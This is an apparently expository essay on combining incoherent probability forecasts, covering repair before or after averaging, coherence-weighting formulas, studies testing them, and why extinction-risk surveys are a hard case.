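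In a large group, repairing each person's incoherent answers before averaging creates a bias. Suppose everyone believes that the wider event has a 10% chance and the narrower one 9%, but each answer has an independent random error of typically three percentage points. Averaging the original answers recovers the one-point gap. Repairing them first raises every negative gap to zero but leaves the exaggerated positive gaps unchanged, so the average gap grows to about 2.2 points. If the inversions, where someone gives the narrower event the higher probability, are mostly noise, it is better to average before repairing. It helps to count the inversions first, because they won't be visible in the average.

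Pettigrew also found that geometric averaging can give different results for the same coherent experts, depending on how the analyst calculates it. In one example, an expert gives a 20% chance of a pandemic in 2019, 30% in 2020 and 50% in neither year, and another gives 60%, 30% and 10%. Geometric averaging puts the chance of a pandemic in either year at 74.3% if the analyst combines the three outcomes and adds up the first two, but at 72.8% if the analyst includes each expert's total for the two years as a fourth forecast when finding the nearest coherent set. Plain averaging gives 70% both ways, which Pettigrew takes as a reason to prefer it.

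The objection has less force for a simple severity scale, where the only rule is that probability can't rise with severity. Averaging log odds question by question keeps coherent answers in that order. The objection applies again when a survey asks for the probabilities of extinction, disempowerment of survivors and the total of the two, because the averaged parts may not add up to the averaged total. Geometric averaging also has the advantage over plain averaging that updating on a new piece of evidence gives the same result before or after the analyst combines the forecasts.

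### When some forecasters answer more questions

The coherent approximation principle gives more influence to people who answer more questions, even if the extra answers add no information. Pettigrew describes the flaw in *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017), a blog post. The same problem arises with these invented forecasts:

| Outcome | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Plain average | Coherent approximation |
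|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 90% | 80% | 85% | 86% |
| Catastrophe with survivors | 8% | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| Extinction | 2% | Not asked (10% implied) | 6% | 4% |

B's first two answers imply exactly a 10% chance of extinction, so asking B for the third number should change nothing. Yet including it raises the combined estimate for extinction from 4% to 6%. Dividing each person's distance by the number of questions they answered raises the estimate without B's third number only to 4.7%.

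Pettigrew solves this by considering every coherent way of filling in the missing answers and measuring distance as the average of the distances to the nearest and farthest completions. When only one completion is possible, as for B, this gives the plain average of 6%. Hess and Levine call the underlying requirement content invariance, meaning that restating something an expert's answers already imply should not affect the result. For a catastrophe survey, the simplest precaution is to fill in every implied answer before combining people's forecasts.

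### Giving coherent people more weight

Coherence weighting treats the amount of repair a person's answers need as a clue to how much that person knows. The analyst repairs each person's answers to make them coherent, records the distance ι between the original and repaired sets, and gives people with a smaller ι more weight in the average. The method requires at least two logically related answers from each person, but no record of past accuracy.

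Researchers have tried several formulas. One gives each person a weight of e^(−βι), where a larger β punishes incoherence more heavily. Another compares each person's ι with the largest in the group, so the least coherent member always gets zero. A third ranks people by coherence and uses 1 divided by the rank. Here are their effects on three forecasters, whose answers for the wider and narrower events head the columns:

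| Formula | 6%, 2% | 5%, 8% | 20%, 50% | Combined narrower event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 14.5% |
| Exponential, β = 10 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 5.9% |
| Relative to the largest ι | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 4.1% |
| 1 ÷ rank | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 9.2% |

All four rows use the repaired answers, so the differences come entirely from the weights. With such a small group, the choice of formula can more than double the estimate.

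### Tests of coherence weighting

The largest test used nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people on events related to the 2008 US presidential election (Wang, Kulkarni and Poor, *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, 2011). The researchers weighted the estimates using two measures of how credible each person was likely to be. They compared this method with unweighted coherent approximation, so the significant improvement they found came from the weights rather than from making the estimates coherent.

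Other studies examined smaller groups. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski and colleagues had 58 psychology students judge general-knowledge statements, and found that coherence-weighted averages were more accurate than unweighted ones. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami studied intelligence analysts, some of whom had learned a standard technique for weighing competing hypotheses. The technique did not make them more accurate, but repairing and then averaging the analysts' answers cut their mean absolute error by 61%. Because that figure combines the benefits of both steps, it is little evidence about weighting.

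Fan and colleagues tested several kinds of coherence weighting in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (2019). They asked people for probabilities directly and also for ratios, meaning how many times as likely one event is as another. Ratios would suit severity questions well, because they give the share of catastrophes that would end in extinction.

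Collins, Mandel and colleagues separate the effects of repair and weighting most clearly, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (2024). They reanalyzed the answers of Karvetski's 58 students and of 2,858 participants in four experiments on statistical reasoning. They repaired everyone's answers before comparing equal and unequal weights, so any remaining gain came from weighting alone. Unequal weighting reduced the mean absolute error by up to 21.4% on the general-knowledge questions and up to 38.0% on the statistical ones. Most of the benefit of adding people came from the first ten or so.

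The students had judged four related statements on each of 60 topics, for example that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. About half of the students judged related statements in a row, and the others had about 60 questions between related statements. Weighting worked better when the statements were far apart. People who know that Armstrong was first will answer consistently even an hour later, while people who are guessing will probably forget their earlier answers.

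Collins and colleagues call this the diagnostic route, because coherence helps identify people who know the answer. But weighting people by their coherence on the other 59 topics helped much less than weighting them by their coherence on the topic being judged, and hardly at all when related statements appeared together.

The 21.4% also depends on the error measure. Mean absolute error rewards exaggeration when the answer is either true or false. Someone who is 80% sure of a statement has an expected error of 0.32 if they answer 80%, but only 0.20 if they answer 100%. Strong weighting tended to favour people who were both coherent and certain, so some of the gain may reflect their confidence. Rescoring the forecasts with a proper scoring rule would show how much.

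This objection applies less to the statistical questions, because their correct answers were themselves probabilities. Participants received information about two species of turtle and could calculate the missing probabilities with Bayes' theorem. Coherence led to accuracy here because the reasoning that made an answer coherent also made it correct. Coherence on one set of questions helped predict accuracy on the other.

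Even so, heavy weighting sometimes became less accurate as groups grew. Four participants had answered 50% to every question, which happened to be coherent but was wrong by about 25 percentage points on average. Larger groups were more likely to include one of them, and the formula then gave that person a very high weight.

A newer approach tests coherence separately from the forecasts. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) presents and validates a questionnaire on how well people understand and apply the rules of probability. An extinction survey could include such a test, so that forecasters' weights would not depend on their extinction answers. But the general-knowledge results are a reason to expect only a modest benefit, since skill with probability is different from knowledge of the subject.

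### Why extinction forecasts are a harder case

The diagnostic route relies on some people knowing the answer, but nobody knows whether humanity will survive until 2100. The other route is more promising, because estimating the chance of extinction from a chain of conditional steps requires correct multiplication. People who multiply well may avoid some errors, but they can still get the steps wrong.

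Coherence weighting can also favour sceptics automatically. A person who answers zero to every question is perfectly coherent and gets full weight. People who give tiny non-zero answers benefit too, because the formulas measure incoherence in percentage points:

| Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction relative to catastrophe | Weight with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10 times as likely | 0.94 |
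| 40% | 45% | 1.1 times as likely | 0.70 |

The first forecaster has made a tenfold error but gets more weight than the second, who is only slightly inconsistent. A forecaster whose answers to such a pair are both below 1% can't be more than about 0.7 percentage points from coherence.

Measuring incoherence in log odds would correct this, but it would penalize people for trying to distinguish between levels of severity. Someone who gives 1% for every level can't produce an inversion. With the factor-of-two errors assumed earlier, someone who tries to distinguish levels whose probabilities differ by a factor of 1.5 would invert about a third of the pairs. Incoherence may therefore come from taking the question more seriously as well as from carelessness, and attention checks and repeated questions would help to tell which.

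As a first test, an analyst could use the XPT's public data to weight participants by the coherence of their catastrophe and extinction answers, then check whether this weighting would have improved the group's accuracy on the near-term questions that have resolved.

A stronger experiment would use nested questions about disasters that happen often enough to score the forecasts. Forecasters could estimate the chance that an earthquake, flood or epidemic in a given country kills more than 10, 100 or 1,000 people in the next three years. Half would see the three thresholds together, and half would see them far apart. Researchers could then use a proper scoring rule to compare repairing each forecaster's estimates before averaging with averaging first and repairing the result. They could also compare weights based on percentage points with weights based on log odds. They would need many countries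 and periods, because it takes several hundred questions to tell a group that is right to say 1% from one that should have said 2%.
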